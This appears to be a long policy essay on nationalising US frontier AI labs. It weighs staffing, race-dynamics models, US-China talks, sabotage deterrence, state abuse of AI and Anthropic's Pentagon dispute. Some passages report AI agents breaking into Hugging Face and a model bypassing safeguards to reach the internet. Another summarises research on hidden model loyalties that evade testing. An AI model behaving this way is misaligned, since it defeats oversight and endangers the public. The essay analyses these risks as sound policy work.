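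Federal law still limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The 2025 limit was $671,000, more than three times the top of the civil-service scale but less than half of OpenAI's average stock award. The same law lets an agency's head make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the agency needs, so a project could pay market rates without a new act of Congress if its leaders were willing to accept the criticism.

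As a contractor's employee, the engineer would also fall outside the Whistleblower Protection Act. A separate law protects employees of federal contractors, except in much intelligence work, but that protection can be slow. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer at a company building the waste treatment plant at Hanford, lost his post there in 2010 after listing technical problems that could make the plant unsafe. The nuclear safety board investigated and found that the project's safety culture had failed. His employer later dismissed him, and in 2015 it settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million.

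Los Alamos lost most of its staff after the war even though a contractor ran it. The laboratory employed more than 3,000 people when the war ended, and within about a year it had only around 1,000. Oppenheimer left in October 1945, and many of the senior scientists went back to universities. Those who remained lived in temporary wartime housing and did not know whether the government would keep the laboratory open. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, it found almost no usable bombs and too few trained people to assemble them.

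The scientists had come because of the war, which was now over. Some returned as consultants in the 1950s, after the Soviet Union tested a bomb and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had publicly opposed that weapon but eventually came back to help build it. A state AI project started in a crisis might also recruit well at first, then lose people once the crisis faded, at about the time it could work more carefully.

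### Who would leave first

Hirschman's school example suggests that the people who care most about safety would be the first to leave. OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits this pattern. Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that roughly half of the company's 30 or so staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. They had lost confidence in the company, and their skills were in demand elsewhere. Judging by the signatures on this year's letters, a takeover aimed at military advantage would give people with similar views an even stronger reason to leave.

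Salary cuts would probably have the opposite effect. Researchers who chose alignment because they fear a disaster have often accepted less than they could earn by making models more capable. If a state project cut everyone's pay to civil-service levels but had a mission its staff believed in, the best capabilities engineers might leave before the safety researchers. The project would then slow down while keeping its internal critics, which some supporters of a takeover would count as a success.

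Apart from pay, staff might stay because they think the project is dangerous. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organization whose harm falls on everyone. A researcher who resigns from a reckless AI project still lives in the world it affects, so the more dangerous she thinks it is, the stronger her reason to stay and argue. Hirschman distrusted this reasoning. He had watched officials with doubts about the Vietnam War stay in President Johnson's government, where colleagues came to treat their objections as a predictable part of every meeting. Some plans for a state project include official channels for dissent, and objections raised there could become just as routine.

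### Why some people would come

Governments can attract AI researchers without matching the labs' pay, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the best current evidence. It began in 2023 as a small government task force and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, an American, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. Job advertisements for technical posts offered up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is high for the British civil service but a small fraction of what a frontier lab might pay the same person.

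The institute had other things to offer its staff. They could test unreleased models from competing companies, which nobody inside one lab can do, and publish much of what they found. They reported to a government that had made AI safety a priority and worked near the ministers who would act on the results. The government also built Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer with about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, though that is modest by the standards of frontier labs.

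A state project that absorbed the labs would have far more computing power than the institute does. It might become the only place in the country where a researcher could study the most capable models, which would strongly attract people as curious as Rotblat's colleagues. The institute's success at hiring would be harder for a state project to repeat. The institute needs a few hundred people, while the labs employ many thousands, and most of its recruits came to check other people's models, not to build them for the military. They also know that if a new government gives the institute a purpose they dislike, a private lab will probably hire them back.

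## Racing at home and abroad

Competition between labs gives researchers who are worried about safety somewhere else to work. It also pushes every lab to hurry, because a competitor may launch first while the lab spends a month on extra tests. Merging the American labs under the government would remove that pressure at home. Chinese labs would still compete, though, and Beijing might respond to an American state project by speeding up. A takeover would reduce racing overall only if it removed more pressure at home than it added from abroad.

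### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability, c, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

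The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the rival decides whether to overtake.

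- If the rival holds back, the leader wins, and the rival can expect s(1 − e).
- To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ.
- The rival therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of s = min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better for the rival than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

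The only enmity in this formula is the rival's. How cautious an American leader can be depends on how much the Chinese side fears an American victory, so reassuring Beijing can improve safety as much as extending the American lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over many possible races by drawing each team's ability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

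| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams are usually safer, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate.

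In Armstrong and colleagues' model, development is safest when teams don't know how close the race is, because they have less reason to take desperate risks. This is a point in favor of a secret state project, which would hide its progress from Beijing. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

### A merger in numbers

In the model, every team has the same enmity toward every other team. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement, and analyzing a takeover requires it, since Beijing presumably fears an American victory more than Google fears an OpenAI one. A simple way to include unequal enmities is to calculate Δ/e for each rival and take the lowest result, because the leader has to be fast enough to discourage all of them.

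Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American lab is 0.05 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a foreign rival with an enmity of 0.6. The leader could maintain a safety level of 0.5 if it faced only the foreign rival, but the domestic rival limits it to 0.25. The domestic rival therefore lowers safety more than the foreign one, even though it is less hostile.

| Situation | Calculation | Safety | Chance of disaster |
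|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | Lower of 0.05/0.2 and 0.3/0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Merger, foreign rival doesn't react | 0.3/0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merger raises foreign enmity to 1 | 0.3/1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Foreign rival also narrows the gap to 0.2 | 0.2/1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, extra enmity takes away most of the merger's safety benefit but can't reverse it as long as the merged project's lead stays above 0.25. If the project also loses a third of its lead, it becomes less safe than the separate labs were.

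The benefit also depends on how close the domestic race was. If the second American lab had been 0.1 behind, the separate labs could already have maintained a safety of 0.5, and the merger would not have made development safer even if the foreign rival had not reacted.

The percentages are far too high to take as forecasts, and the model greatly simplifies the race. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, whereas today a lab that launches a month late still finds customers. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some also improve the product, such as those that stop an AI agent from lying to its users. It also treats each team's ability as fixed, so nobody can catch up by stealing the leader's weights.

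*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that expected to suffer most from its own accident would take more care than the formula predicts. Teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. In reality, a team that wrongly thinks its methods are safe will cut corners without realizing it is taking a risk.

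### What one American project would change

In the model, a merger matters by changing two numbers, the lead over China and China's enmity. In a note they describe as rough, Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought went through the ways a single Western project could affect them.

Their main argument in favor is that by pooling their chips, the American labs could train better models than any of them could alone, which would extend the lead over China. A country with a longer lead can stop for a few months at the most dangerous point without being overtaken, so speeding up early could make development safer later. In the example above, raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.5 to 0.67 if Beijing's enmity stayed the same.

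Pooling the labs' computing power would produce only a one-time gain. If the computing power behind the best models grows about fourfold a year, merging four equal labs would equal roughly a year of growth at best. The real gain would be smaller, because labs use many of their chips to serve customers, and a government would have to cut off those customers to free the chips for training.

Several things could shrink the lead again. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects would probably try fewer new ideas. China might pool its labs' resources in response, possibly faster and more efficiently than the United States. Beijing already steers its labs without owning them, so it would have less to change. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from.

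Politics could also stop the government from using its lead to slow down. A president who merged the labs to beat China would find it hard to announce a six-month pause just as the project approached its goal, because voters and Congress would have heard for years that every month counted. A private lab doesn't have to explain a delay to the public in those terms, though it does have to explain it to investors.

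A merger also wouldn't end every race at home, because teams inside one project can compete, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. Regulation could make a race between separate labs less intense by holding them all to the same tests, which would make them less dangerous than they look in the example.

Competition can reward safety too. Hadshar and Davidson note that developers have a reason to build safer systems to the extent that customers want them and can recognize them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a stronger claim for what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

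Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. But there is some outside evidence that practices spread. In September Anthropic committed to letting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, check its safety work. That month AI executives signed a White House accord urging similar steps across the industry. A single project would have no competitors to learn from and no pressure to match their better practices.

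Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They think centralizing would probably intensify the race with China, and that regulators could handle much of the domestic racing. They also say nobody should be very confident either way.

### When both sides would rather wait

China's reaction would depend on what its leaders think their options are. A company considering an irreversible investment usually gains by waiting, and it should wait longer the more it could lose from a mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this reasoning fails in a race for AGI, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The players go ahead as if the risk weren't there, however large the possible catastrophe.

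The size of a possible catastrophe can stop affecting a country's decision to race. In a hypothetical example, two countries are close to deploying a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it. Each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and being first to deploy successfully is worth 50. If country A is sure that B will deploy tomorrow, A faces an expected loss of 100 whatever it does. Deploying today adds an expected gain of 45, so A deploys, with an expected result of −55 instead of −100. A disaster ten times worse wouldn't change A's choice, because A would face the larger expected loss either way.

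But if both countries waited, each would score 0, which is better than −55. A's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to wait. With these numbers, A should wait if it puts that chance above 45 percent. If the disaster meant a loss of 10,000, a chance of about 5 percent would be enough. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal to a country that thinks its rival might wait, but not at all to one that is sure its rival won't.

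Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a similar point about real states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to be defenseless within months has a strong reason to start a war before then. A rushed project is also more likely to lose control of its system, and even if it keeps control, the officials in charge could use the system against their own democracy.

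They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so agreements tend to collapse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which advocates of racing tend to leave out of their calculations.

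The disagreement is about how much being first is worth and how likely disaster is. If being first were worth 200 in the example, deploying would have an expected value of 80, and A would race even if B promised to wait. People who think alignment is nearly solved, or that coming second means subjugation, see the race as a prisoner's dilemma and will consider talk of trust naive.

A takeover could make China more or less convinced that the United States intends to race. If the American government seized the labs and announced a race, China would have good evidence that it didn't intend to wait. A government that took over the labs to slow them down, and let foreign inspectors watch, would give China more reason to hold back than any private lab could.

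### Sabotage

A rival that is falling behind can also attack the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and possibly escalate to missile strikes on data centers. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

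For this reason, Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a plan assumes that China would do nothing while the United States gained permanent dominance. They would rather both countries accept that neither can safely rush to build superintelligence, and they suggest building data centers far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

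The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. Everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has exploded, but a training run for a dangerous system looks much like an ordinary one, and a large part of AI progress comes from better software, which satellites can't detect. A state trying to deter a rival would have to guess when the rival had gone too far. It could strike too early and start a war over a harmless system, or strike too late to stop a dangerous one.

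Even if the theory is only partly right, it counts against a takeover that moves the best work to one guarded site. China would know where to attack, and it would more readily see that site as a military target than it would a commercial data center that also serves foreign hospitals. But inspectors could watch one site more easily than a dozen, if the two countries ever agreed to let them.

### What governments have raced for

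In November 2024 the top annual recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would stay private but receive long government contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

Safety played no part in either step. The commission wanted the United States to win, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Critics replied that the report offered little evidence of this and that Chinese leaders were talking more about spreading AI through the economy. Any takeover based on this proposal would have started with the mission that Hadshar and Davidson worry about, in which a pause looks like defeat.

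The original Manhattan Project is a test of what happens to such a mission when the rival disappears. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Rotblat left over this, but he was an exception. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

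Robert Wilson, the physicist who had complained about the hand-stacked experiments, held a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilization. He stayed on, and decades later he said he couldn't understand why he hadn't reconsidered when Germany was defeated.

The government still had a reason to continue because the United States was at war with Japan. Officials had never regarded Germany as the only target, and in 1943 a committee had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. But the project did not slow down when the race with Germany ended. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, and the scientists were under heavy pressure to test the bomb first. They set it off in New Mexico on July 16, the day before the conference opened, after waiting about an hour and a half for a thunderstorm to pass. Fallout reached ranch families whom nobody had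 warned. Soldiers stood ready to evacuate people nearby but moved no one.

A state can also race because it overestimates its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, analysts working from satellite photographs cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably about four. The United States had several times as many and still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

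This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer. Teams in their model may not know a rival's ability, but they know its possible range and aren't biased about it. The missile gap grew out of fear, secrecy and an air force that wanted more missiles. The agency that estimates a rival's strength may also be the one that would get the resulting funding.

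Intelligence services sometimes underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. An American government that dismissed every warning about China would also be making a mistake.

Outsiders can check the AI gap better than they could count missiles in 1958, because Chinese labs release many of their best models for anyone to download. Still, the two sides of Washington's debate describe the gap differently. Amodei says American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

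If an American takeover led Beijing to make its own labs secret, outsiders might no longer be able to download and test Chinese models. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI would then depend on intelligence gathering, as estimates of Soviet strength did in the 1950s, and would reach the president through agencies with a stake in the race.

### Slowing down without a takeover

Two decisions by OpenAI in the second half of 2026 provide evidence on whether private labs can slow down. In July it paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

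Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They didn't ask for a merger or state ownership.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few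 months apart.

By his figures, a merged project could also pause for six weeks and lose a much smaller share of its lead, or pause for longer and lose the same share. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by about three months, a six-week pause uses up half of that lead. Against a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, the same pause uses up between about a tenth and a quarter.

The delay itself gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much it postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models didn't stop.

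Counting the days of delay is an incomplete way to judge the decision. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal before a more valuable model exists, the benefit doesn't depend on how much later that model arrives. But nobody outside the company can yet say what it has achieved in that time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks this matters more than the six weeks, if the company keeps doing it as AI research speeds up. In its model, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days for everyone. The project estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five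 months.

These estimates are the forecasters' own and highly uncertain, but they suggest that a rule covering all the labs would achieve far more than one company's restraint. In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made the same complaint about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

The labs can't easily arrange this among themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the usual obstacle when rivals agree to hold back a product. A takeover would solve the legal problem because labs with a single owner wouldn't need an agreement between rivals. Congress could also solve it by permitting such agreements or by imposing the same limit on every lab.

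Competition with China would limit how much any domestic arrangement could slow development. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a merged project that used its whole lead for caution would barely gain a year, the low end of what he thinks would help.

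The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If Beijing refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and the forecasters agree that the pace should slow, but disagree about how long alignment will take and whether China would reciprocate American restraint.

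### Talks with Beijing

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

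They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Pacific countries. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

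The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that American labs must stay ahead because that is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

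In the model's terms, the hotline and the military understanding might lower each side's enmity a little, while the chip limits widen the American lead and probably raise Chinese enmity. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit how fast either country trains new AI models. They made this progress while the American labs were privately owned, so talks don't require a takeover.

A takeover might help the United States reach a more ambitious deal with China. The US government can't promise that Anthropic or Google will stop a training run, because no law lets it order them to, but it could make and keep that promise about its own project. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their missiles partly because the two governments owned them.

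State ownership also makes it easier to break such a promise. The Soviet weapons program behind the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak broke a treaty that had no inspection system. At a private lab, rivals, customers or departing staff might notice an illegal training run and talk about it. Inside a classified project, very few people would know about the run, and they would risk prison for revealing it.

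## When the government itself is the danger

Few people would know what a classified AI project was doing, and that would matter most if the officials in charge wanted to use it against their own citizens. They could do so even if the project kept its weights secure and never lost control of a model.

### Why rulers need other people

A government that wants to abuse its citizens needs many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch a population of 16 million. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9, 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, the armed units waiting for them held back. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin and did not want to start shooting.

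Civil servants can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

The argument that a takeover would endanger citizens starts from this dependence on other people:

1. Officials who want to abuse their power need soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them will refuse.
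2. Advanced AI can do a growing share of that work.
3. Whoever trains an AI system has a lot of influence over whose orders it follows.
4. A takeover gives officials control of the training. It also removes the independent developers who could refuse them, expose them or sell comparable systems to everyone else.

If all of this is true, a few officials could do things that now require the consent of thousands.

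AI is most advanced at surveillance. Governments can collect far more messages, location records and purchase histories than their analysts could ever read, and a model can read all of them. AI is much less able to replace soldiers. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which turns sensor data and other records into recommended targets and has helped the US military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. People still have to fuel, arm and repair the aircraft. With today's models, an official and a small staff could probably monitor a country's population, but they would struggle to control it by force.

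*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a leader could replace people who might object to illegal orders with AI systems that obey him personally. A soldier can swear an oath to a constitution and disobey such orders, but an AI system has whatever loyalties its training gave it. The paper also warns of hidden loyalties, where a model behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person, and of leaders who keep the most capable systems for themselves while everyone else uses weaker ones.

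Training could also make abuse harder. Developers could teach models to refuse illegal orders, and a model would not fear for its job or family as a police officer might. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules of this kind, along with checks for hidden loyalties. But after a takeover, the officials whose orders a model might need to refuse would control its training.

### What independent labs add

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why one project would concentrate power more than several would. Nobody outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

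Suppose four labs have comparable models and each has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request from the government. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. A single project that was just as independent of the government would have only a 50 percent chance of agreeing, so by this measure a merger looks safer. But the director of a state project would work for the people making the request, who could replace him if he refused.

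If each of four independent groups had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model, the chance that at least one found it would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Independent labs are therefore much more useful for exposing abuse than for blocking it, since a government needs only one willing supplier.

Hadshar and Davidson weighed the benefits of merging the Western labs against the danger of concentrated power. They judged a merger "probably net bad", but were very uncertain. They think concentrated power could make humanity's future much less valuable, because fewer people would shape it and a small group might seize permanent control. They also expect a merger to bring little benefit, partly because of how China would probably respond. They had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks in its own rules.

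Someone who expects one lab to pull far ahead would see less to lose from a merger, because power would end up in a few hands either way. Someone might also accept a higher chance of dictatorship if they think that private labs are likely to lose control of their models soon and that a merger would greatly reduce that risk. Hadshar and Davidson admit that they find these trade-offs very hard. Their verdict is also about the number of projects, and the state could control several labs without merging them. Those labs could still check each other's models, but they would all answer to the same president.

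### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the best available evidence of how a government behaves when a lab refuses it something. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' emails and memos.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement, since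 it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

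Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other vendors would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

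Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and several other agencies were ending their use of Claude, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads paused work that used it.

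The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on March 2. Lin described the memo as the government's entire rationale. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, on the day Anthropic received its official letter, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

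Other labs, including OpenAI and Google, took the work despite staff protests. Toh and Mullins write that the deals with other AI companies appear to give the military more control over how it uses their models. But they add that the Pentagon has struggled to remove Claude from important systems, and that it's unclear whether it has found an adequate replacement.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress makes the laws the military must follow, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use is making military policy, and it could do so for good reasons or bad. A different executive might forbid the military to use his model to defend an ally, or withhold it until the government dropped an investigation into his company. Michael said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private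 company".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made the argument more carefully. He accepted that national security should not end judicial review. He said a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but it can't reasonably become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon also had a practical worry about depending on Anthropic. According to Michael, the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role its technology had played. Michael wrote that the episode made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working.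 Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and Lin found that the company could not switch Claude off once the military had it. Still, a commander has good reason not to want to depend on a supplier's assurances during a war.

According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the military wanted neither of the prohibited uses, mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits barely restricted what the military wanted to do, and the dispute was almost entirely about who should decide.

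A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes is a weak safeguard because government lawyers decide first whether a secret program is legal, and judges may not see it for years. The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under an interpretation of a surveillance law that stayed secret until Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. Such a promise would have allowed the phone records program for as long as it stayed secret.

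The argument for elected control also supports letting the government choose another supplier, which nobody disputed. Former national security officials, including members of the Society for the Rule of Law, told the court that the government was free to prefer a different product but could not punish Anthropic for its beliefs about the dangers of its own system.

### Owners nobody elected

People who favor a takeover reply that private owners could abuse the same power. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts company leaders among those who might try to seize control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes in Meta, and OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive in 2023. An executive who gave a model a hidden loyalty to himself might need only a few engineers to help him. The Constitution's limits on searches and censorship don't apply to private companies, voters can't remove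 the companies' owners, and journalists can't use freedom-of-information laws to get company documents. On this view, the courts, Congress and elections make the state a more accountable owner.

But companies don't have police or armies, and a government can stop a company. In June, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models within hours. No outside body can do the same to a government. A takeover would give control of the most capable AI to the institution that can already arrest people, so the checks on that institution would have to work better than they do now. The Anthropic dispute tested all three of those checks.

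### What the courts did

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts at once, and the courts gave opposite answers.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the label under the older law |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the label under a 2018 law |
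| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Ruled the actions against Anthropic illegal |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the label under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that the older law covered sabotage by adversaries, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. She wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

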